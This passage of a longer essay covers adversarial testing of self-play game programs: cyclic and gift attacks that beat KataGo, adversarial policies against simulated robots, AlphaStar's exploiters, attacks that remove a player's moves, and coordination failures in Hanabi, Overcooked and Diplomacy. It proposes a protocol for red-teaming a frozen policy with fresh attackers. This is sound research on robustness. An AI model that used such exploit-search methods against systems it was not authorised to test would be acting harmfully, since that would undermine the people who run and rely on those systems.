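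For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. Then the adversary trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had met, but an adversary trained after the final round of defence still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

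They then trained a fresh adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds did make some attacks much harder. They also made the program weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version.

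The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary adapted to it.

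| Program attacked | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10% | | 97% | |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023, gift attack | 6% | 91% | | |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023, cyclic attack | 13% | | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024, cyclic attack | 9% | | 75% | 56% |
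| Nine rounds, last adversary | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | 467% | | | 78% |

These figures include the compute used to train the earlier adversary from which each attack started. (Wang and colleagues had put the first share at 14%, using a lower estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.) The transformer's figure is so high because the program took little compute to train. It took 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while the original cyclic adversary alone had taken 2,223. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 400 more. The result shows that changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, but it doesn't show that beating a transformer trained on KataGo's scale would take little compute.

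### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and reasons in the same way has little incentive to explore, and may settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. The evidence for this is indirect. The vulnerable programs were trained in similar ways, and the transformer experiment makes the convolutional network a less likely cause. The researchers don't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general, or that a much deeper transformer would do better.

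Wu gives a more specific account. Whether a group survives usually depends on its eyes, the empty points it encloses. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for groups that loop back on themselves. Because such groups are rare in self-play, the network judges them by patterns that fit the common cases.

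Adding examples helps, but rings vary in size, in the eyes they contain, in how many empty points each group still has next to it, and in whether other groups are fighting nearby. A human who understands why the ring is in danger can handle most of these variations. KataGo seems to need examples of many of them, so an attacker can search for one that the training missed.

Self-play can leave a gap even when it covers the right positions, because the program may fail to learn from them. Nim may be an example. In this game, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses against correct play if every column contains an even number of ones, as with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11). Bei Zhou and Søren Riis reported in *Impartial Games* in 2022 that AlphaZero-style programs struggle with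 Nim as the number of heaps grows. They argue that this happens because neural networks have trouble learning this kind of odd-or-even rule, whose result can flip with a single object.

By March 2026, when Go Magic published its conversation with Wu, KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the cyclic positions it had once got wrong. Wu still called the problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks up to April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that there were also transformer networks by August. Neither source gives results against adversaries, and the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The known attacks seem to work less often now, but how hard it would be to develop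 a new attack on the 2026 networks is unknown.

### Strength is not a single ladder

In most sports, people assume that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Results with this property are called transitive. Rock, paper, scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game, because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other.

The experiments on KataGo contain a full cycle of this kind. The original cyclic adversary beats the original KataGo, the original KataGo beats the version hardened in nine rounds, and the hardened version beats the original adversary. Amateurs complete another cycle, since they beat the adversary but lose to KataGo. Wang and colleagues had reason to expect otherwise, because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

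A rating based on ordinary games cannot show this weakness. KataGo's ratings come from about two million games between its own networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to its site. KataGo is also strong against people. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat it 2–1, according to Lantz in *go lives*. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that he needed a two-stone handicap and had more time to think. A few years earlier, the author who used the cyclic attack on a KataGo bot gave it a nine-stone handicap and won. Results against conventional opponents therefore give a planner no basis for predicting how a policy will fare against an unconventional one.

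The same thing had happened earlier in simulated sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, published in 2020, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that OpenAI had trained by self-play to wrestle, take and defend penalty kicks, and run past a blocker. One adversarial blocker learned to fall over and wave its limbs. It never touched the runner, but the runner stumbled because its input included the blocker's strange posture, which upset its control of its own body. When the researchers hid the blocker's position, the runner did far better against this adversary and worse against a normal blocker. These robots played below human level, but KataGo's losses showed that even very great skill may not fix the problem.

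### Practising against opponents who look for weaknesses

If a copy shares the player's blind spots, the obvious remedy is to practise against more varied opponents. OpenAI's robots did this to a degree by facing several policies and older versions of themselves. DeepMind went further by training a league of players for AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in 2019.

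AlphaStar's main agents trained to beat everyone in the league, including past members, and played more often against opponents that gave them trouble. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents, however badly they played against anyone else, or looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The developers periodically reset exploiters to an earlier state so that they would start searching again. The main agents then had to learn to beat the strategies the exploiters had found. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league for human players, but its skill did not come from self-play alone because it had also learned from human games.

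The exploiters look for weaknesses during training, as Wang and colleagues did afterwards. They widen coverage because they are rewarded for finding what the main agent handles badly, and they can try plans that a generally good player would reject. But the main agent learns only about the weaknesses they find. Wang and colleagues suggest that such populations might make Go programs more robust but would need more computing power, and they did not test this. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, which resemble a tiny league with one exploiter, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. This suggests that finding attacks would use most of the extra computing power.

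These results give some reason for optimism. Defending against an attack that doesn't change takes little computing power, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Wang and colleagues also found that the repaired KataGo took more computing power to beat than the unrepaired one. Faster methods for finding varied attacks could shift the advantage toward defenders.

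### What a live opponent can and cannot copy

A sceptic could say that none of this resembles a real contest. The attackers could play a frozen program as often as they liked and look up its reply to any position. A general or a negotiator never has that kind of access to an opponent. Pim Niemeijer had twenty games to find a weakness in Ataraxos and lost fifteen of them.

The objection is strong against the machine adversaries, whose success rate fell to 6.1% or less against programs they had not trained on. It is weaker against the human expert, who beat the bot on the public server without access to its network, though he needed the records of attacks on a closely related one. Someone who rehearses a plan should therefore ask whether opponents can obtain the policy, or something similar enough to practise on, and whether it will stay the same while they do. Attackers can obtain a trading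 program sold to many firms and practise on it while it stays the same, but a secret plan used once gives them little to practise on. Even then, an opponent might happen to make a move that the rehearsal never covered.

A policy can also change during a match, as the poker program Libratus's did against the four professionals. Its precomputed strategy covered only some bet sizes, because no-limit poker allows too many to prepare for them all. During the day, it calculated responses to other sizes as they came up, while the professionals looked for bets it handled badly. Overnight, it used their bets to choose which missing branches of the game to compute strategies for, then added those strategies to its plan for the next day.

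Brown and Sandholm used the opponents' moves to find holes in Libratus's own strategy, not to exploit the opponents' habits. The repair worked under favourable conditions. A new bet size was still a legal move in a game the program could calculate, Libratus could lose only a limited amount through each hole in a day's play, and there was time to make repairs overnight. If an opponent finds a gap that decides the contest at once, there is no time for such a repair. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs that update while an attacker is still learning might be a better defence than fixed ones, but they did not build such a program.

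### Testing with a fresh attacker

KataGo's defences looked sound against every attack used in their training but failed against new ones. A planner should therefore train an opponent solely to beat the finished policy, and report how much effort that took.

Tseng and colleagues measure this with training-compute robustness, which applies to a policy that uses a fixed amount of computation per move. At level *p*, it is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an opponent that beats the policy at least a fraction 1 − *p* of the time, using no more computation per move. Dividing this amount by the computation used to train the policy gives a share that can be compared across cases. At the 50% level the share should never exceed 100%, since an attacker could repeat the original training and produce an equally strong opponent. A share of 5% means that training the opponent takes one-twentieth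 of the computation used to train the policy.

In practice the test has four parts.

1. Freeze the policy and let the attacker query it freely. If real opponents will have less access, run the test again with that restriction and report both results.
2. Start some attackers from known attacks and others from scratch or from an early stage. The cyclic attacks on KataGo came back mostly through further training of old adversaries, while the gift attack came from an early version that had not learned the old method.
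3. Vary how much time the policy has to think. The fresh attacker's fall from 81% to 4% is as important to someone who can afford 4,096 visits as the 81% is to someone who can't.
4. Let ordinary players face the attacker, and ask people to examine the losses. If the attacker beats the policy but loses to amateurs, it has found a specific weakness and not a better way to play. If a competent person would have avoided the losing move, the policy is also adding a risk that its human predecessor did not have.

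*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a screening method that takes less compute than a full training run because it doesn't train an opponent. It searches for a varied set of situations in which a policy does badly. This can show where the policy is weak, but an attacker would still have to steer a real game into those situations.

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the compute needed to beat the policy, because a cleverer method might need less. A failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, so a report of one is more useful if it says how hard the attacker tried, for example that opponents trained with up to 10% of the policy's own training compute, from three different starting points, never won more than one game in twenty.

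## Testing what happens when the opponent changes the rules

KataGo's attackers needed only legal Go moves. In an open-world contest, an opponent can also change the available moves or their payoffs. In the two-route game, the equilibrium attacker takes N one time in three and secures an average payoff of 4/3. Suppose the defender now turns the southern route into a trap, so that attacking S when it is unguarded gives the attacker a payoff of −2 instead of 2.

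| | Defender guards N | Defender guards S |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes N | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker takes S | −2 | 0 |

The defender then guards N. An attacker who keeps the old policy still chooses S two-thirds of the time and loses 2 each time, and earns 0 on N, for an average of −4/3. N is now better than S wherever the guard stands, so an attacker who retrains on the new table always chooses N and earns 0.

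The old policy scores 8/3 less than the +4/3 expected from rehearsal. Half of the loss comes from the rule change, which lowers the best result an attacker can secure from 4/3 to 0. The other half comes from failing to adapt. Measuring the two halves separately is useful because more practice can recover only the second. To recover the first, the attacker needs something new, such as a third route or a way to disarm the trap.

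The attacker's loss from failing to adapt depends on when they learn of the trap. If the defender announces it in time for the attacker to retrain, that loss is zero. If the attacker discovers it by walking into it, they lose 2 once and then switch to N. Over ten attacks, they lose about 2 in total, compared with 13.3 for an attacker who never adapts. In a contest with only one attack, learning from the trap doesn't help, and the expected loss is 4/3 either way.

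The loss also depends on how the defender picks the change. Suppose the defender could have put the trap on either route. With the trap on N and the guard on S, the old policy would lose only 2/3 per attack, half as much as with the trap on S. A defender who knows that the attacker prefers S will therefore put the trap there. In the original game the attacker could have published the mix without doing worse, but not once the defender can change a payoff.

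### Changes announced in time to retrain

Self-play works well under a new rule if someone supplies the rule and enough time for training. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tried nine small changes to chess, such as forbidding castling or letting pawns move sideways, and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each one. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied the resulting games.

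The new programs used the new moves heavily. When pawns could move sideways, sideways moves appeared in 99.6% of games and made up 11.4% of all moves. The change also affected pieces whose own moves stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues estimated each piece's value, with a pawn worth 1, by fitting a formula that predicts a game's result from the difference in piece counts alone.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
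|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns may advance two squares at any time | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Giving up four pawns to win a rook is a good trade by the classical values, but it loses material when pawns can move sideways. So a rule change that seems to concern one piece can make a player's judgement wrong even in positions where nobody uses the new move. Openings changed too. The Chigorin Defence is slightly inferior but playable for Black in classical chess. With sideways pawn moves, White won every game in a small sample that started from it.

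Tomašev and colleagues had no outside opponents to measure the new programs against, and relied partly on Kramnik's judgement that the programs played well. They also did not test the classical program under the new rules.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, ran that kind of test on other board games. They trained an AlphaZero-style network for 20 hours on each variant of nine games. Then they had networks trained on one variant play another, without further training, against the network trained on that variant. A change in board size often did little harm. Networks trained on small boards frequently won more than half their games on larger ones, perhaps because smaller boards allowed more training in the 20 hours. But when the shape of the board or the winning condition changed, the transferred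 network usually won almost none of its games.

Changing Hex to Misère Hex reverses the winning condition, so a player who connects their two sides of the board loses instead of winning. A network that has learned to connect the sides will therefore make moves that lead to a loss in Misère Hex, and a more skilled network may lose sooner.

After 20 more hours of training on the new variant, most transferred networks matched or beat those trained only on that variant. A few still lost nearly every game, although they had trained for twice as long in total. The worst results came from transfers between two different games, Diagonal Hex and ordinary Hex. Draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, so the network may have learned to predict the wrong results. Earlier training can therefore be worse than none, so a planner with time to retrain should try training from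 scratch as well as updating the old network.

### Keeping up with a game that its publisher revises

Retraining a program from scratch each time the rules change may take too long. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Its publisher, Valve, regularly revises the items, abilities and map. OpenAI trained a team of five programs, OpenAI Five, to play it between June 2018 and April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe how they kept training the same network through three new versions of the game and many changes to their own software. The last update before the match against the world champions, Team OG, came eight days earlier, and OpenAI Five won 2–0.

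The developers called their method surgery and performed it more than twenty times. If a new version of the game added an item, for example, the network needed new inputs. They enlarged the network and set the connections from those inputs to zero, so that at first it played exactly as before. Further training then changed those connections wherever the new information helped.

Where possible, they also introduced changes gradually, raising the share of practice games that used a new feature from none to all. If the program's skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. They started doing this after they gave the network control of buyback, the option to pay for a dead hero's immediate return. A hand-written script had handled buyback until then, and the network used it badly at first. Because every practice game now included this misuse, the network began to adapt its whole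 strategy to such games, and its overall skill dropped.

Berner and colleagues estimate that surgery cut training time to 10 months, compared with 40 if they had restarted after each major change. But when they trained a new network from scratch on the final version, it took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won more than 98% of its games against the old network. Part of this advantage came from settings the developers had worked out during the first ten months. They also report that the old network had levelled off at a lower skill than the new one reached, so it may have kept habits from rules that no longer applied.

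OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although this counts 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. This is good evidence that it could handle inventive opponents within one version of the game. The results don't show how it would cope with a rule change made during a match or one aimed at its weaknesses. Valve's updates didn't test the second case either, because Valve published them for everyone and did not design them to defeat OpenAI Five.

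The human players had also agreed to play a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the developers excluded items that let one player control several units. Such limits are reasonable in an exhibition match, but an opponent with something to lose has no reason to agree to them.

### Changes discovered during play

If nobody announces a change, the player can rely only on its earlier training and what it learns during play. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how much the earlier training helps by itself. They trained a chess network to imitate Stockfish's moves on about 525 million positions, then gave it positions unlike any of these. The network had not learned by self-play, and it chose moves without searching ahead.

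The network's ability to make legal moves held up much better than its skill. All of its moves were legal in ordinary positions, and 96% were legal in starting positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

Over whole games, its play got slightly worse in Chess960, where the aim is still checkmate. It came last in its tournament in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. An observer may therefore see only legal, sensible-looking moves from a player whose plan has stopped working.

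*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports similarly uneven results for Atari video games. The study trained agents on the default version of a game, then tested them on its variants. The agents kept a surprising amount of skill, especially in Breakout, but the amount depended on the change, and they needed further learning to make up the loss.

In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to address this problem. Research teams built agents for settings such as Monopoly and a copy of the video game Angry Birds. Evaluators then changed the setting without telling the agents what would change or when. They assessed whether an agent noticed the change and how well it played afterwards.

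The attacker can easily notice a new rule in the two-route game, because no earlier attack on S has led to a loss. Real results are noisier. Suppose that even before the trap, one attack in ten on unguarded S failed by chance and lost 2. A single loss would then prove little. An attacker who abandons S after every loss will often do so for no reason. Waiting for three losses in a row makes a mistake unlikely, but the attacker loses 6 in the process. Before the contest, a planner should decide which results would count as evidence of a new rule, and how large a loss to accept in gathering it.

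AI systems have become much better at working out unknown rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the games. According to the foundation, the best AI model at release scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

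An AI system therefore does not necessarily fail when it meets rules it has never practised. But the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 environments stay the same while the player explores, and nobody gains by misleading it. A live defender could leave S safe until the attacker had come to rely on it, or set the trap only on days that mattered. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure how well a system discovers rules, which is necessary in such a contest, but not how well it does so against someone who is hiding them.

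### Changes chosen to hurt

An opponent who can change the rules will look for the change that does the most damage. Often this means removing a move that the other side's plan depends on, as network defenders do when they patch a flaw that an intruder was using. Two preprints by Arahan Kujur, an independent researcher, study this kind of change in very small games.

Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card, and can bet one more chip in a single betting round. A program that learned by playing both sides averaged −0.041 chips per hand as the first player, close to the equilibrium value of −0.056. Halfway through training, Kujur removed the first player's ability to bet or call, so it could only check, and then fold if the other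 side bet.

| Change for the first player | Opponent | Average result per hand |
|---|---|---|
| None, before the removal | Keeps learning | −0.041 |
| Every real choice removed | Fixed equilibrium policy | −0.228 |
| Every real choice removed | Keeps learning | −0.926 |
| Opening bet removed, can still call or fold | Keeps learning | −0.065 |

The opponent that kept learning found that betting won every hand. A perfect opponent would win the full chip each time, and the remaining difference comes from the random moves the learning method makes to explore. Learning faster would not have helped the first player, since it had no decisions left to make. When Kujur restored the moves, the first player's results recovered quickly.

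The removal seems to cost about 0.19 chips per hand against the fixed opponent and about 0.89 against the one who adapts. Someone who rehearsed a plan with the rule change but kept the opponent's behaviour fixed would therefore have seen only about a fifth of the loss.

Keeping one choice prevented nearly all of the loss here, but a single spare option is not always enough. The first player reached its remaining decision in almost half of all hands, and that decision, whether to call or fold, was important. According to Kujur's analysis, an option gives little protection if it seldom comes up and none if it never does. The harm also depends on which option the player loses. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best individually by betraying the other, losing the option to cooperate did the player no harm.

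In those experiments, Kujur decided in advance which moves to remove. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) instead trained a second program to choose them. The victim practised for 500 hands with some of its moves missing, then the attacking program adjusted which ones it removed, and this cycle repeated 20 to 25 times. In four versions of Leduc hold'em, the victim lost 2.2 to 4.8 times as much as when moves were removed at random. In the largest version, where the victim can face 5,531 situations, it lost 0.09 per hand with all its moves, 0.63 with random removals and 3.00 when the attacking program chose the removals.

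In a pursuit game on a five-by-five grid, the prey tries to reach a goal while a predator tries to intercept it. When Kujur permanently removed the prey's ability to move up, its average score hardly changed, from 0.70 to 0.71, because it found another way round. When an attacking program instead chose which move to remove at each position, the score fell to −0.58, because the prey could not plan around losing whichever move it needed most at that moment.

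Training with random removals gave little protection. In Leduc hold'em, a victim trained with randomly removed moves lost 1.82 per hand to the attacking program, compared with 2.45 for one with standard training, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Training with a fixed set of random removals did not help at all. A planner makes the same mistake by varying prices, delays or weather at random in a simulator and concluding that the plan can withstand change. Random variations show how the plan copes with bad luck, but an opponent will look for combinations that chance would rarely produce.

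Retraining did not reduce the victim's losses either. A normally trained player lost 0.58 per hand when the removals first took effect, and 2.65 after both sides had continued to train under them. Retraining from scratch gave almost the same result, 2.71. The opponent was probably learning to exploit the missing moves faster than the victim could adapt. In terms of the two-route game, most of the eventual loss came from the change itself, and a test run immediately after the change would have missed most of that loss.

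The two preprints differ on how much less the victim loses to a fixed opponent than to one that keeps learning. When the attacking program chose the removals in Kuhn poker, the victim lost 0.841 per hand to a fixed opponent and 0.975 to one that kept learning. In this test the fixed opponent was a frozen copy of the learner, not an equilibrium player, and the attacking program could choose removals that suited that copy. This may explain why the fixed opponent's failure to adapt mattered so little. The 0.841 figure is also very uncertain, at plus or minus 0.36.

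These are toy games in single-author preprints, and many of the comparisons rest on five training runs, so the exact ratios will not carry over to a trade dispute or a war. The attacking program was also unusually powerful. It could remove a move at the moment of decision, and in most tests it could see the victim's private card. When the program saw only public information, the victim still lost 1.71 per hand, compared with 0.98 under random removal. It therefore seems reasonable to have someone with a motive choose the change, and to let the opponent adjust to it before measuring the result.

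### Letting the opposing side use its surprise

Organisers can include a capable, motivated opponent in a rehearsal and then prevent that opponent from doing what a real one would do. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side could not intercept them. Then he struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats, and in the simulation sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

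The organisers refloated the ships and continued so that the assembled troops could practise landings and other operations. Restarting does not in itself harm a rehearsal. AlphaZero lost millions of practice games and started again after each one, but it used every loss in its training.

The organisers also restricted what the opposing force could do next, for example by ordering it not to fire on aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper gave up his command during the exercise and later complained publicly that it had become scripted. The official report also acknowledged that the organisers had constrained the opposing force's free play until the outcome was scripted. The American side won, but only after the organisers had ruled out the moves it most needed to practise against.

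OpenAI also restricted its opponents when it limited the heroes and items in Dota 2, but it published the limits and claimed victory only in that version of the game. A restricted exercise can be useful in the same way if its organisers claim no more than they tested. The later stages of Millennium Challenge could still test whether units could communicate and land on schedule, but not whether the overall plan would survive an opponent like Van Riper. The plan had failed the only test in which the opponent could act freely.

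Some restrictions are unavoidable, since nobody will let an opposing team sink real ships or bankrupt a real supplier. The organisers should record every requested move that they refuse. They can then examine those moves in a separate simulation or, if that is not possible, report that the plan is untested against them.

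## Rehearsing against people instead of copies of the player

Van Riper could upset the American plan because he was a person with his own ideas about how to win. People are slow, expensive and hard to recruit, so the opponent in most rehearsals is instead a copy of the player, a program that searches for the worst case, or a model built from records of what people did.

Rehearsing against a copy of the player can be enough in a two-player zero-sum game, where an opponent's mistakes only help a player who has prepared for the best reply. The choice of rehearsal partner matters more as a plan depends more on other people's help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, a program that prepares for the best reply gets 3 points if the human makes that reply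 and 7 if the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, the program goes for a shared prize of 8, but a wrong move by the human leaves both of them with 1, the lowest score available.

### How copies develop private conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game.

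Partners who understand each other can make a hint mean more than its literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Two copies of a player can develop this habit by accident. If one plays that card after a blue hint and it scores, training strengthens both the hint and the response. A red hint would have worked just as well, so another pair may settle on red, or on a different card.

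In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) compared how well agents play with copies of themselves and with other partners. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting point and the network design. They then paired each agent with itself and with the others trained by the same method.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained agent |
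|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are nearly identical, so practice results did not reveal the problem. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

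Other-play, Hu and colleagues' remedy, is easiest to understand through a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together settles on one of the nine and always scores 1, but players from two such pairs match only about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can single out without having met.

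Other-play finds such choices by changing what self-play maximises to

*π*\* = arg max E[*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))]

Here *J* is the expected score, *π*¹ and *π*² are the two players' policies, and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, *φ* shuffles the colours, so a habit that depends on blue no longer works during training. The method removes only conventions that depend on the shuffled labels. For example, one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

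Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. Separately trained copies are a useful first test because a program that fails with them will probably fail with people, but a program that passes may still do badly with people.

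### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a network on half of this data to imitate the players. They then trained a program with the imitation as its partner, and compared it with programs trained by self-play or within a population of programs.

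Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three programs. The program that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other programs in the remaining two, where the imitation was a poor match for human play.

The rivals failed because of habits that had worked with copies of themselves. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one. When its human partner filled the bottom pot, the program stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the rivals usually played as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

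People learned to work around these habits, which Carroll and colleagues think is why the gap was smaller with real people than with a second imitation network. Rehearsing with a fixed human model can therefore exaggerate a failure as well as hide one. But if the people are the ones adjusting, a good joint score may hide their extra work.

Later researchers tried to replace human records with more varied practice partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. But training with partners who work in different ways does not prepare an agent for people with different goals. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with varied partners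 kept adding onions when a person wanted to make tomato soup, which produced soups that nobody had ordered. Its practice partners had differed in skill and habits, but all had learned to maximise the game's reward.

More recent agents try to infer a partner's strategy during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study with 119 participants in which such an agent scored significantly higher than two other strong agents. Human-AI pairs still generally scored lower than AI pairs in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), where 40 people played with several kinds of agent. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

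Training one agent across many kitchens may also help. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that later work found this kind of self-play generalised better to both new people and new kitchens. They get their best results by varying partners and kitchens together. Self-play may therefore sometimes prepare a program for people. All this evidence comes from short video games, though, where everyone knows the possible actions and a misunderstanding wastes a few seconds.

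### Self-play in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player can hardly win without such help, but only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

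In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first used a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the map and its enormous number of possible orders but removes the need for allies. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and, after a correction for luck, averaged 78% over 26 games on both sides. However, a program trained only to beat DORA won 86% of games against DORA's strongest version, which shows that it still had weaknesses of the kind found in KataGo.

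In the seven-player game, an equal share of the points is about 14.3%. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games. One copy of SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Each program was therefore at a disadvantage among players who followed the other's conventions, but SearchBot's disadvantage was much larger.

DORA also scored badly with a second version of itself. The only planned difference between the two training runs was the random starting point, but a single copy from one run scored 3% to 8% among six copies from the other. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two groups can each coordinate perfectly among themselves but fail to coordinate with each other. Seven-player Diplomacy thus seems to have several incompatible equilibria, like the driving game. More self-play would improve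 DORA's play within one equilibrium without moving it towards the one people use.

### Keeping self-play close to human habits

Training a program on human games first does not solve the problem, because the program drifts from human habits during later self-play. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) introduced DipNet, a network trained on more than 150,000 human games, which its developers then trained further by self-play. The self-play version did better among other self-play programs but worse among programs that imitated people.

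Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevent this drift with a penalty that applies throughout training. Each player *i* maximises

*u*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) − *λ*ᵢ KL(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ)

The first term is the player's expected score when it follows policy *π*ᵢ and the others follow *π*₋ᵢ. In the second, *τ*ᵢ is a policy learned by imitating human games, KL measures how far the player's policy departs from it, and *λ*ᵢ sets how strongly departures are penalized. This penalty keeps the program close to human play, whereas a similar one in Ataraxos kept it close to random play.

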